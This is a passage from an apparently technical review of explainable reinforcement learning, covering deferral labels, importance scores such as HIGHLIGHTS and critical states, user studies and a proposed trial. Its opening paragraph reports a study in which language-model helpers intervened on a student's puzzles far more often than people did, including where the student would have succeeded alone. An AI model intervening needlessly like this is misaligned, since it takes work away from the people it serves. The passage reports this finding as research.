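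Language models also step in too readily when they are the helpers. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), models watching a student work on brain teasers intervened 94 per cent of the time, and much earlier than human helpers, who intervened 74 per cent of the time. On the six questions the student would have solved alone, the models intervened 72 per cent of the time without full information and never with it, while people intervened about 40 per cent of the time in both cases. The models seem to have intervened because they were unsure whether the student would succeed, while people had other reasons to speak.

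### Reading a log of handovers

The agent's confidence may be the same on two occasions when only one leads to a handover, because the expert is busier on the other. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that shares its questions with experts who work through a queue. The best rule is to hand over when

chance that the model's answer is right < 1 − M/c

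where c is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the cost of adding one more question to the queue, including the delay for later questions. M depends on the backlog and the time left. With c = 1 and M = 0.1, the system hands over any answer with less than a 90 per cent chance of being right. If a backlog raises M to 0.4, the threshold falls to 60 per cent. An answer with a 75 per cent chance of being right would go to an expert on a quiet day and straight to the user on a busy one.

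Some handovers also serve to gather information. The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues starts with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy and refines it using the experts' verdicts. Early on, it may hand over questions that the model answers well because its estimate is still too low.

Tiredness can have the same effect as a queue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates people whose accuracy rises with practice and then falls as they handle more cases. On one set of images, the classifier is right 65 per cent of the time. The simulated person starts at 70 to 90 per cent and eventually falls towards 40 or 50 per cent, so a hard image that should go to the person early in a session should stay with the classifier later. The paper's method was more accurate than methods that assume human accuracy stays constant,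 on all four sets of images and at every rate of handover.

The timing of a question can mislead too, because an agent may notice that it lacks a requirement long before it asks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that can search for a missing requirement, do other work in the meantime, or ask a person with limited time.

To support firm conclusions, a log would need to record the agent's confidence, the penalty for asking for help, the helper's state and what the agent would have done itself at each step. If the agent would have made the same choice as the helper, the handover changed nothing at that step. Decisions that the agent kept are harder to check. In Saketos and colleagues' system, nobody learns whether an answer was right unless it went to an expert. Sending the experts a random sample of the other answers would show how often the agent was confident and wrong.

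## Whether the marked states are the important ones, and whether they help people

Anyone with an agent's Q-values can score the importance of each state without training the agent to defer. Deferral labels are worth the extra work only if they pick out the important states better than such scores do, or are more useful to people. Researchers have tested some of the scores with human participants but have hardly tested the labels.

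### Importance scores that need no deferral

Three scores are common, and all of them start from the value of the best action:

- The *action gap* subtracts the value of the second-best action.
- *Importance advising* subtracts the value of the worst action. Torrey and Taylor used it in 2013 to decide when one agent should advise another. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, use it to choose video clips that summarise an agent's behaviour.
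- The critical-state score subtracts the average value of all the actions. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state *critical* if this score exceeds a threshold.

The critical-state score has the same formula as the lazy-gap with a uniform random default, but its Q-values come from an ordinary agent and include no control penalties. Its threshold also does not affect training, whereas η changes what a lazy agent learns.

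The table applies the scores to two invented states with four actions each, and to the strip with the bridge.

| State | Best minus second-best | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions pay 1, one pays 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| One action pays 1, three pay 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Strip, square A | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Strip, square B | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Strip, square C (bridge) | 0.19 | 2.00 | 1.05 |

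In the first state, the action gap is zero because three actions are equally good, even though the fourth loses everything. The action gap on the bridge is only about twice its value at A, again because the second-best move is close to the best. The best-minus-worst score is about 25 times higher on the bridge than at A. However, it can't distinguish the first two states, even though a careless agent would fail three times as often in the second. Amir and Amir acknowledge a related weakness, which is that when an agent has many possible actions, the worst may be one it would never consider.

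The best-minus-average score depends on both how bad the mistakes are and how many actions are mistakes. It is the average gap between the best action's value and each action's value. With n actions, it lies between 1/n and (n − 1)/n of the best-minus-worst score, because the best action's gap is zero, the worst action's gap equals the best-minus-worst score, and the other gaps lie in between. The first two states in the table are the extremes for n = 4.

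Huang and colleagues also define critical states without Q-values, as states where the agent is nearly certain which action to take. This works only if training rewards the agent for acting randomly where the choice of action matters little, since an agent trained without that reward may be nearly certain everywhere. They found the Q-value version more reliable in practice.

### The comparison on Key-Door-Treasure

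Jacq and colleagues compared the lazy-gap with the action gap and importance advising in the gridworld *Key-Door-Treasure*. They coloured each square by its score, with separate maps for the agent with and without the key. For the lazy-gap, they used penalties of 0.03 and 0.05. The lazy-gap singled out the states that led to picking up the key, passing through the doors and reaching the treasure. The action gap highlighted the whole best route evenly. Importance advising mostly followed closeness to the reward and did not pick out the important actions.

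Jacq and colleagues compare the maps only visually, on one small task, and give no numbers for how well each map matches a list of key states.

The two scores also differ in both their formulas and their Q-values, and the maps do not separate these effects. If the agent has four moves, the lazy-gap is at least a quarter of the best-minus-worst score for the same Q-values. Where importance advising is high and the lazy-gap is close to zero, most of the contrast must therefore come from the Q-values, which in a lazy-MDP include later penalties and later random moves. The comparison does not include a map of Huang and colleagues' score, which would separate the two effects because that score averages over the actions but leaves out the penalties.

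The machine tests in *StateMask* come closer to providing that missing evidence than their labels suggest. With a uniform average, the lazy-gap that Cheng and colleagues calculated after training is the same as the critical-state score. They cite both *HIGHLIGHTS* and Huang and colleagues as the source of Value-max, but neither work ranks states by value alone. The poor results of Value-max in *Pong* are therefore not evidence against importance advising.

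### Choosing the better Pac-Man agent

Amir and Amir tested whether people judge agents better after watching the agents' most important moments. Their program ran 50 games, scored each state by the value of its best action minus the value of its worst, and kept the five highest-scoring states. It cut a 40-step clip around each one so that viewers could see what came before and after.

They trained three agents to play *Ms Pacman* for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants recruited online watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play for them, earning 10 cents for each correct choice. The first experiment, with 40 people, compared the important clips with random clips and with clips from the start of play. The second, with 48 people, added a version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which avoids filling the summary with similar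 moments. It compares each new moment with the most similar clip already in the summary, and replaces that clip only if the new moment scores higher.

Amir and Amir report the effects as odds ratios. The last column converts each ratio into the share of choices people would get right with the first kind of summary if, for example, they got 50 per cent right with the second.

| Comparison | People | Odds ratio | 50% would become |
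|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against opening clips | 40 | 12.09 | 92% |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 40 | 2.38 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, second experiment | 48 | 3.06 | 75% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 48 | 5.15 | 84% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, two weakest agents only | 48 | 4.2 | 81% |

Opening clips did so badly partly because they misled viewers. The best agent took more risks early in the game, and viewers held this against it. Random clips are a fairer comparison. The advantage over them appeared in both experiments, though in the first it was significant only for the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games.

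People's confidence did not reliably follow their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers don't know what a short summary has left out. A study that measured only how well people thought they understood the agent could therefore miss a real benefit or report a false one.

A useful summary based on deferral labels would have to choose varied examples, as HIGHLIGHTS-DIV does. A lazy agent playing *Breakout* takes control whenever the ball nears the paddle, so a full list of its control states would show nearly the same scene many times.

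These experiments show that important moments help people tell a strong agent from a weak one. They do not test whether people can predict what an agent will do or find its faults. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly criticizes the studies by Amir and Amir and by Huang and colleagues as mainly about how proficient an agent seems and whether to trust it.

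In *I Don't Think So* (2021), people who saw the situations in which two agents disagreed were better at comparing the agents than people who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries. When a lazy agent's default is an older agent, its control states are similar to these situations. They might also help people judge what further training had achieved, but no study has tested this.

### Critical states and when people take over

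Huang and colleagues asked whether people who have seen an agent's critical states know when to take control from it, a question closer to the purpose of deferral labels.

Their first study used *Pong* and 72 people recruited online. They built five sets of critical states by hand instead of using a trained agent. One set was correct, and the others contained errors such as a wrong action, an unimportant state or a missing important one. A sixth group saw no states and only read that the agent won 95 per cent of its games. Participants then looked at six situations and said whether they would take over in each.

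Showing people a wrong action sharply reduced their trust in the agent, but leaving out a critical state or including an unimportant one did not. People who saw a set with either of those last two flaws tended to take over slightly more often than people who saw the correct set, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). Almost half of the people who saw the correct set chose to take over in critical situations, even after seeing the agent act correctly in similar ones.

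The weak response to missing states suggests that people who rely on deferral labels could overlook an agent's mistakes. If an agent with a random default wrongly defers on a bridge, the bridge will be missing from the list of control states. To catch the error, a viewer has to think of the bridge, notice that it isn't listed, and realise that the agent will move at random there. Most participants did not clearly make this kind of inference in *Pong*, a much simpler setting.

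In the main study, 60 people judged two neural-network agents that steered a car past slower traffic. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once in 700 steps. The other had trained for 3,000, crashed about once in 640 steps, and failed in a few simple situations that the first could handle. Each person saw both agents in one of three ways: ten critical states per agent, ten random states, or a minute of continuous driving. To avoid showing near-identical critical states, Huang and colleagues sorted the most critical tenth of 10,000 recorded states into ten groups and showed the highest-scoring state from each.

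Participants then rated how likely they were to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical. People who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take over from the worse agent than from the better one (p = 0.001). Neither of the other groups made this distinction. Trust ratings showed a similar pattern, but the differences between groups were not significant.

Huang and colleagues combined the answers for all seven critical situations, so the test shows that people distinguished the agents, but not whether they took over in the situations where the worse agent fails. People who saw critical states were also less likely to take over from either agent. This is good if they had been interfering needlessly, but it could be dangerous if the list of critical states omits a situation the agent handles badly.

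Huang and colleagues offer a simple rule for using such a list. A person should leave the agent alone in situations the person considers unimportant, and in important ones where the list shows the agent acting correctly. If a situation seems important but nothing like it is on the list, the person should take over. The rule suits a lazy agent with a random default even better than an ordinary agent, because the lazy agent moves at random when it defers, while an ordinary agent may still act well in a state it scores as unimportant. With a competent default, the rule would cause needless interventions, because the default may already handle situations missing from the list.

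### A vote on which highlights look right

The *StateMask* paper contains the only comparison with human participants that includes both mask labels and a version of the lazy-gap. Cheng and colleagues recruited 41 people who were easy to reach (a convenience sample). About 29 per cent were experts or had published on explaining reinforcement learning, 51 per cent knew something about it, and 20 per cent had never heard of it.

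Participants watched videos of *Kick-And-Defend*, the robot penalty shoot-out, with the important steps highlighted by *StateMask*, EDGE, Value-max or the lazy-gap calculated after training. They chose the highlights that best matched their intuition. *StateMask* received 71 per cent of the votes when the agent was near-optimal and 59 per cent when it was weaker. Random voting would have given it about 25 per cent.

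Cheng and colleagues conclude that their method helps people understand an agent better, but the vote measures only what people prefer. Highlights can match a viewer's idea of good play without matching what the agent relies on. This is a particular problem for the weaker agent, whose results may depend on moments that a sensible player would ignore.

When Cheng and colleagues attacked the agent in this game, attacks at the steps chosen by *StateMask* did about as much damage as attacks at the steps chosen by the lazy-gap. Yet at most 29 per cent of participants preferred the lazy-gap's highlights for the near-optimal agent.

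### Methods without a study of people

Jacq and colleagues did not test their labels on anyone else. They compared the Atari frames with their own intuitions already knowing which frames the agent controlled, and nobody tried to guess the control states beforehand.

Pouget and colleagues did not run a user study either, and say that any strong claim about interpretability would need one. They point to research on programmers using fault localisation, the software-testing technique behind their rankings. Some of those studies found that programmers don't work through a ranked list in order, which casts doubt on its usefulness. A later, larger study with professionals found substantial improvements, even when the tool was mediocre.

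This evidence applies only partly here. A programmer can read a suspicious line of code and see what is wrong, but someone looking at a highly ranked state sees only a picture and an action, not why the neural network produced that action.

The tests described earlier of causal policy ranking, clustered ranking, *RICE* and *MAGIC-MASK* measure rewards or agents' behaviour, not what people learn. Emunds and colleagues have not yet tested the rules of NEXUS on human readers.

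A different way of choosing important states has some support from a user study. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) group states that the agent's policy connects by likely paths, then mark the states that many paths out of a group pass through. In a four-room gridworld, the method marks the doorways. The study asked people to predict the agent's behaviour, and Luss and colleagues report that their method led to better understanding.

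Such *strategic states* show where an agent is heading, which is not necessarily where a mistake would have serious consequences. Suppose the method groups A, B and C on the strip. The path from A to the goal passes through B and C, and the path from B passes through C, so A scores 0, B scores 1 and C scores 2. The bridge ranks first, but the scores would be the same without the water. A viewer could use them to predict the robot's route without learning that one square is dangerous.

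### Tasks with right and wrong answers

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers who work on explaining agents routinely leave people out of their evaluations, and that when they include people, they often measure opinions such as confidence. Gyevnar and Towers want tests of what people can do with an explanation, such as debugging an agent or working alongside it.

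Several recent studies set tasks of this kind. None of them tests deferral labels, but their designs could be adapted to do so:

- *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) has people predict an agent's next move in a gridworld, first without an explanation and then with one. Each person's first answer provides a baseline, though the second may improve simply because the person has had more time to think.
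- In *CausalXRL* (2026), people choose an agent's likely strategy in a battle game from a list such as "build a barrack, then more workers". One group sees diagrams of causes and effects, and the other can look back at earlier states. Because the groups differ in two ways, a difference in their scores would not isolate the effect of the diagrams.
- *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not, and asked them to identify what caused an agent to fail. It also measured satisfaction, trust and mental effort separately.
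- *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) built driving agents that switch from one policy to another after a trigger, such as being in a certain lane above another car. Thirteen graduate students tried to find the trigger, eight with an interactive tool and five with HIGHLIGHTS. The researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the fault, but groups this small can reveal only very large differences.
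- *From Actions to Words* (2025) compares written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips by asking people to match each summary to a video of the right agent. One of the three agents moves at random, which makes the task relevant to a lazy agent with a random default.
- *xSRL* (2024) recruited 270 people, 30 for each of its studies, and asked them to predict an agent's action and whether it would succeed. It chose the states with the highest estimated risk, so its questions concern situations where a wrong prediction matters.

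### A trial of deferral labels

A trial could use a lazy agent in a gridworld with corridors, junctions and bridges. Everyone would watch the same recordings of the same agent, and random assignment would decide which marks they saw:

1. No marks.
2. The agent's actual control labels.
3. The same number of marks at randomly chosen moments.
4. The same number of marks at the moments with the highest best-minus-average scores, calculated without control penalties.

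The random marks are necessary because any highlight makes people look more closely. If the real labels do no better than random marks, their placement doesn't help the viewer. The fourth group would show whether the labels are better than a score that needs no special training.

In one possible task, people would predict the agent's next move in situations that were not in the recordings. This would test whether they can generalise from what they have seen instead of just remembering it. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) used this design with a gridworld and an HIV-treatment simulator.

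A lazy agent needs a different scoring rule, because nobody can predict a random move better than chance. Suppose the agent has four moves, takes control at 20 per cent of steps and defers to a random default at the rest. Even someone who knows its policy perfectly can expect to predict only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40 per cent, of its moves. Participants should therefore predict whether the agent will choose for itself and, if so, which move it will make. The trial would score the two predictions separately.

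The other task would be to find a planted fault. The faults should include some that the labels are likely to hide:

| Planted fault | Likely effect of true labels |
|---|---|
| The agent turns the wrong way at a junction it controls | Helpful, because a mark points to the junction |
| The agent leaves a bridge to a random default | Helpful only to people who notice the missing mark |
| A hand-written default makes an error in a deferral state | Harmful if people search only the marked states |
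| None | Shows how often people report a fault that isn't there |

A trial with only the first fault would make the labels look better than they are. The second fault would test whether people overlook missing states, as they did in Huang and colleagues' *Pong* study. The third requires a different default from the second, so each participant would need to see several agents. Using several agents of each type would also reduce the chance that the result depends on one network's quirks.

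Participants also need to know what the default does, and the trial could measure how much this matters. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) used four groups to test two ways of choosing clips, each with and without a second kind of explanation. Similarly, the trial could give half of the people with true labels a description of the default and show the other half only the marks. If those who see only the marks treat every deferral state as safe, the labels are misleading without the description.

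The trial would have to be larger than most of the studies above. Suppose half of the people who don't see the marks find a particular fault, and the marks raise that share to 70 per cent. If each person gives one answer, the trial needs about 93 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the marks raise the share only to 60 per cent, it needs nearly 390 per group. Asking each person about several agents would reduce the number of people needed, but not in proportion to the extra answers, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

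## What deferral leaves unexplained

Even if such a trial succeeded, it would show only that the labels help people find the important decisions. The labels would still reveal little about how the agent makes those decisions, or about what would happen if several changed at once.

### Knowing when but not why

*BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) mentions that neural-network agents playing *Pong* tend to rely on the position of the opponent's paddle rather than the ball. A slight change to the game can make this shortcut fail. Two lazy agents, one tracking the ball and the other tracking the opponent, could take control at the same moments, just before the ball arrives. Their labels would then be identical and would not show which agent had learned the shortcut.

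Jacq and colleagues accept this limit and leave "why" questions to other methods, but the labels can at least reduce the work those methods require. If an agent takes control at 50 of 1,000 steps, a person has 50 decisions to investigate. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, for example, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) use a tool called LIME, which varies the features of a state and weights each one by its effect on the agent's choice. They then search recorded play for short rules that use the heavily weighted features. One rule for a *Pac-Man* agent is to go north when the nearest pellet is to the north, a particular ghost is to the west, and no wall blocks the way north or west.

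Someone could run the same procedure on a lazy agent's control states alone. The rules would cover only part of the policy, because the method prioritizes accuracy over breadth. They would also describe what usually accompanies an action, which may not be its cause.

A control label also does not show whether the agent chose well. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) similarly say that earlier methods for revealing an agent's critical states cannot pinpoint the states where it is prone to error. The rules that Tappler and colleagues extract can partly help identify such errors. Someone who knows that a maze works the same way in every direction can turn a rule for going north into a matching rule for going south, and make the agent follow it. If the reward rises, the agent had learned the right move for going north but not for going south. Tappler and colleagues used this method to find agents'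 weaknesses in six *Pac-Man* tasks and five driving tasks.

### The choices that stay inside the network

An agent that takes control in 5 per cent of states still uses a neural network to choose its actions there, and deferring in the other states does not make that network easier to interpret. One solution is to replace the network with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

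*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) trains such trees by adding actions to an MDP, much as a lazy-MDP does. Each new action tests a condition, such as whether the distance to a wall is above 0.5, and incurs a small penalty. The network that picks the actions receives only the results of tests made since the last real move, never the state itself. It must therefore treat all states with the same results alike, as a decision tree does. A program can then extract the tree and discard the network.

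In principle, a lazy agent could also use a tree to choose its own actions. Its tree would have to handle only the control states, so it might be smaller than a tree for the whole task. But those are also the states where the right action is likely to depend on fine detail, so the tree could still be large.

The decision to defer is as hard to interpret as the choice of action. The rule G(s) > η is simple, but a network estimates G, so the rule doesn't show how close a ghost must come before a lazy *Ms Pacman* agent takes over from the default.

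Shindo and colleagues show that the switch between policies can be readable. Their agents combine a neural policy with a policy made of logical rules, and further rules set the weight of each policy in every decision. In *Kangaroo*, the player climbs ladders past monkeys that throw coconuts. The neural policy gets more weight when a monkey or a coconut is close, and the logical policy gets more when nothing is around. On a scale where a human scores 100, these agents scored 474 in *Kangaroo* and 95 in *Seaquest*, compared with 98 and 61 for a DQN. In both games they did better with readable switching rules than with a neural switch.

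The division between the two policies partly reflects the designers' choices. A language model wrote the logical rules, and Shindo and colleagues deliberately did not tell it that the player can punch monkeys, so the network had to learn that skill. They also added a term to the training objective that discourages the agent from relying on only one policy. When the network takes over near a monkey, this therefore reflects both the game and the instructions given to the language model.

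Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, make deferral depend on distance. Their policy stores a few example states, each with an action, and blends those actions according to how close the current state is to each example. A default action, which is to apply no force, always has a weight of 1. If the weights of the examples add up to W, the default's share is

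1 / (W + 1)

This share is 10 per cent when W is 9 and 91 per cent when W is 0.1. A large share therefore shows that the robot is in an unfamiliar state. Unlike a lazy agent's label, the share does not depend on the stakes. The method uses straight-line distance, which works for joint angles but works poorly for images, because two images of similar scenes can differ in most of their pixels.

Even a short formula can mislead a reader. In *SMOSE* (2024), a robot arm has several simple controllers, and the one with the highest score acts. One controller scores about −2.5y + 6.4d and another about −2.6y + 10.3d, where y is the target's position on one axis and d is how far the fingertip lies beyond it. *SMOSE* interprets both formulas as favoring their controllers when y is negative and d is positive. But the second score is always higher under those conditions. When y is negative, the first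 controller can outscore the second only if d is also negative, for example when y is −1 and d is −0.1. A person can read each formula alone but has to compare them to know which controller acts.

### Readable defaults and their share of the decisions

A half-trained network used as the default is as opaque as the agent itself. A program or a small decision tree is readable, but it is unclear how many decisions it can handle.

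Most work on this question concerns classifiers. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) studies systems that send each case to either a readable model or a black box, and defines a system's transparency as the share of cases that go to the readable model. Applied to agents, this measure is informative only if the default does something useful. A lazy agent that defers to a hand-written program at 90 per cent of its steps would be 90 per cent transparent, but so would one that defers to random moves just as often, even though "move at random" explains almost nothing about how it plays.

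Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024), in *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, give a more useful example, a system that classifies mammograms by trying a short list of rules in order, starting with "if the shape is round and the margin is circumscribed, the growth is benign". If no rule applies, a neural network decides. Three rules covered 63 per cent of the test cases. The whole system was 79 per cent accurate, within one percentage point of the network alone.

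They also prove that their algorithm finds a reasonably good list whenever one exists. If the best list has k rules, covers a share c of the cases and is wrong on a share b of those, the algorithm's list has at most 4k rules, covers at least c/2 and is wrong on at most 4b. For example, if the best list has three rules, 80 per cent coverage and 2 per cent mistakes, the algorithm's list has at most 12 rules, at least 40 per cent coverage and at most 8 per cent mistakes. The proof assumes that the rules' answers don't affect which cases come next, so it doesn't carry over to an agent.

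Frost and colleagues point out a problem with using a separate switch to choose between rules and a network. Suppose a lazy *Pac-Man* agent has a default program with the rule "if no ghost is near, go to the closest pellet". In one state without a ghost nearby, the agent defers. In another, it overrides the program and turns away from the pellet. The rule then does not fully explain the first move, because its condition also held in the second state, where the agent moved differently. Frost and colleagues avoid this by applying the rules first and calling the network only when no rule applies. A lazy agent could work the same way, but it could no longer override a wrong rule.

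The share of readable decisions varies widely between systems:

| System | What a person can read | What stays opaque | Readable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mammogram classifier of Frost and colleagues | Three rules | A network for the remaining cases | 63% of test cases |
| The game agents of Shindo and colleagues | Rules for moving around and for switching | A network for shooting, punching and dodging | Falls during training in *Seaquest* |
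| NEXUS, by Emunds and colleagues | Rules for choosing a skill | A network for each skill | Every choice of skill, but no single move |
| The robots of Akrour and colleagues | Example states and their actions | Nothing once training is over | Every move |

In *Seaquest*, the agents relied mainly on logical rules at first. As they improved, they reached stages with more enemies and left more decisions to the network. An agent can therefore become harder to interpret as it improves, even if its rules stay the same.

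Decision trees can also be too large to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits trees to neural policies that use 50 input features. Each agent's tree has about 1,800 questions when limited to 15 per decision, and about 4,200 when limited to 20. A person could trace any single move through the smaller tree in at most 15 steps but could not take in the whole policy. By contrast, Akrour and colleagues taught a simulated four-legged robot to walk with only ten example states, although each state has 28 numbers.

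Even when a lazy agent has a high readable share, the network still makes the decisions that people probably most want to understand, because it handles the states where the default falls short. Classifiers with a fallback have the same weakness, since their rules cover the easier cases.

### The agent with a penalty and the agent without one

An agent trained with a control penalty behaves differently from one trained without it, and the labels describe only the penalized agent. In *Frostbite*, the lazy agent scored twice as much as an ordinary DQN, so its labels can hardly explain how the DQN played. At the earlier fork, a lazy agent with η = 0.04 turns left to avoid later penalties, while an ordinary agent turns right. Someone who studied the lazy agent to understand the ordinary one would misidentify both its route and its important decisions.

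This does no harm if people use the lazy agent itself, though they may have to accept a lower score, as in *Zaxxon*. A smaller penalty reduces the drop in score, but a very small one makes the labels sensitive to errors in the estimated lazy-gap.

Before applying the labels to an ordinary agent, researchers should show it and the deferring agent the same states and count how often they choose the same action. Frequent agreement in the control states would make the labels more credible, though the two agents could still depend on those choices to different degrees.

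Labels found after training describe the agent people already have, but the tests push it into situations it would not normally reach. Suppose a robot at a junction can go right to the goal, for a reward of 1, or up into a side room. If the robot has learned to leave the room and go on to the goal, the detour earns a discounted reward of 0.81 with γ = 0.9. A random move at the junction then lowers the expected reward by 0.095. But a trained robot that always went right may never have learned the way out. If it gets stuck, the detour earns nothing and the random move lowers the expected reward by 0.5, more than five times as much.

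The larger figure is accurate for this robot, and it is useful when a faulty motor could push the robot into the room. But it would be a misleading description of the junction, where a wrong turn is easy to correct. Replacing only one action at a time does not avoid the problem, because one wrong move is enough to enter the room. Recording how often the agent visited each state in ordinary runs would help, since it would show that the failures began somewhere unfamiliar. A lazy agent with a random default would probably have wandered into the room many times during training and learned to leave it.

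### Two chances to pick up a key

Two of an agent's decisions may be able to substitute for each other, as when the paddle could reach the ball by moving at either of two moments. Suppose an agent passes two keys on its way to a door and can pick up each one or do nothing. The door comes right after the second key, and the agent earns a reward of 1 there if it holds either key. The default does nothing. The trained agent picks up the first key, and would pick up the second if it had missed the first. Replacing either choice alone with the default doesn't lower the agent's reward, but replacing both leaves it with no key and no reward.

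In a lazy-MDP with γ = 0.9, taking control at the first key is worth 0.9 − η. Deferring there and taking control at the second is worth 0.9 × (1 − η), or 0.9 − 0.9η. The second plan is slightly better because its penalty comes later, so the first key gets a deferral label and the second a control label. If picking up the second key fails one time in ten, the second plan is worth only 0.81 − 0.9η. For any η below 0.9, this small change in reliability makes the agent take control at the first key and defer at the second.

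Random sets of replacements give a different answer. Suppose the procedure of Pouget and colleagues replaces each choice with probability 0.2 in 1,000 runs. On average, the agent misses the first key in 200 runs and both keys in 40, and only those 40 fail. If the description of a state leaves out whether the agent holds a key, both choices have an Ochiai score of

40 / √(40 × 200) = 0.45

The two keys have the same score. In this example, the score is the square root of the replacement probability, so raising that probability to 0.7 would raise the score to 0.84 without changing the task. If the description does include the key, the second choice scores 1 when the agent has no key yet, because every replacement at that point leads to failure.

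A mask network that replaces actions with doing nothing can keep both choices, only the first or only the second, and the agent's return is the same in all three cases. Without a bonus for masking, which of these the network learns may depend on its random starting weights. With a small bonus and γ = 0.9, the best mask replaces the first choice and keeps the second, because an earlier bonus is worth more.

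| Method | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|
| One replacement at a time | No effect | No effect |
| Random sets, key not shown in the state | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Random sets, key shown in the state | 0.45 | 1 if the agent has no key |
| Lazy agent | Deferral | Control |
| Mask network without a bonus | Keep or replace | Keep or replace, but not both replaced |
| Mask network with a small bonus | Replace | Keep |

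These results are all correct. The smallest set of choices that the agent must keep contains one key, but it can be either key, and with ten keys there would be ten such sets. Each lazy agent or mask gives one of these sets. If one run shows that the first choice is unnecessary and another shows the same for the second, someone combining the results could wrongly conclude that the agent needs neither.

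Testing choices in pairs would catch this case, but 1,000 states form 499,500 pairs, and some combinations involve three or more states. Levin and Chockler try to catch such combinations with less computation by grouping states that matter in the same runs.

Another possibility is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit, which averages what each choice adds over every order in which the choices could be added. It gives each key half the credit, but it would also do this for two choices that were both essential. Replacing one choice at a time distinguishes the two cases, since the loss is zero if either choice is enough and the whole reward if both are essential. Reporting both measures would be more informative than reporting either alone.

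### Rare decisions with large losses

In *Rivers and Bridges*, the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 100 for falling. Suppose a bridge is missing a plank in one run in 2,000, and the robot must step around the gap. The default walks straight ahead, which is right in all the other runs.

An exact solution of the lazy-MDP handles this well. The missing plank is a separate state with a lazy-gap of about 101, so the agent takes control there at any ordinary penalty. The gap compares outcomes from that state onward, so it doesn't depend on how rarely the robot gets there.

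Methods that learn from samples can easily miss the damaged bridge. In 10,000 training runs, the robot meets it about five times. If the robot's network barely distinguishes the damaged bridge from the intact one, it may learn a value close to the average gap over both, 101/2,000, or about 0.05. With η = 0.1, the robot would then defer on every bridge, including the damaged one.

Tests based on average reward would not reveal the error. If the default acts at the missing plank and the agent behaves normally elsewhere, the average reward is

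0.9995 × 1 − 0.0005 × 100 = 0.9495

This is a loss of about 5 per cent, so a pruned policy with this fault would still pass the test of recovering 90 per cent of the original reward. A mask with the same fault would change the return about as much as the masks in *StateMask* did on average.

The test runs may contain no sign of the danger either. With a replacement probability of 0.2, the default acts at the missing plank in one run in 10,000 on average. The chance of this happening at least once is under 10 per cent in 1,000 runs and about 39 per cent in 5,000. Even if it does happen, a test that records only pass or fail does not distinguish a fall into the water from any other failure to reach the goal.

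Someone who knows about the danger can start test runs at the missing plank, and the first run with the default would reveal the problem. Recording each state's worst result as well as its average would also help, once the runs include the missing plank. Neither remedy would reveal a danger that nobody has thought of and that never comes up in testing.

A readable default has an advantage here because a person who reads "on a bridge, walk straight ahead" can ask what happens when a plank is missing, without waiting for 2,000 runs. Topin and colleagues point out that decision trees also allow formal verification, in which a program checks a property for every possible input. Such a check could find the fault however rare it is, if the tree's inputs and the property both cover missing planks.

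### Readable by design or explained afterwards

These limits bear on a wider dispute over whether to build readable models or explain opaque ones. *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* argues for readable models and calls it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy. Frost and colleagues, however, say short rule lists cannot match more flexible models on many real problems. Their mammogram system lost very little accuracy, but it still used a neural network for more than a third of cases.

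Fitting a readable copy to an opaque agent has a further drawback in sequential tasks. Akrour and colleagues explain that a copy's mistakes lead it into states the original seldom visited, where it is more likely to make further mistakes. If a copy makes a mistake at one step in 1,000 and never gets back on course, it spends an average of 4.9 steps off course in a run of 100 steps. In a run of 200, the number of steps off course nearly quadruples, to 18.8. Topin and colleagues add that a tree fitted after training can be arbitrarily worse than the policy it imitates.

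Akrour and colleagues therefore prefer to learn a readable policy from the start, and theirs matched neural networks on several robot-control benchmarks. But they note that a simpler policy may need a different strategy, such as crawling where a network would run. A readable crawling policy is little help to someone who has to understand the running robot. Explaining an agent after training doesn't reduce its performance or require the rule-checking that NEXUS needs. Tappler and colleagues show that it can also reveal faults that people can then correct.

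Researchers still work on both approaches. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable copy to an opaque one. For decision trees, more works fit the tree afterwards (17) than learn it directly (10).

A lazy agent falls between the two approaches, since its labels are part of its design but its own choices come from a network. Frost and colleagues say that partly readable systems may be unsuitable where regulators require an explanation for everyone. If a lazy agent's default is readable, the default's rule could explain a deferred decision, but the only explanation available in a control state would be that the agent had overridden that rule.
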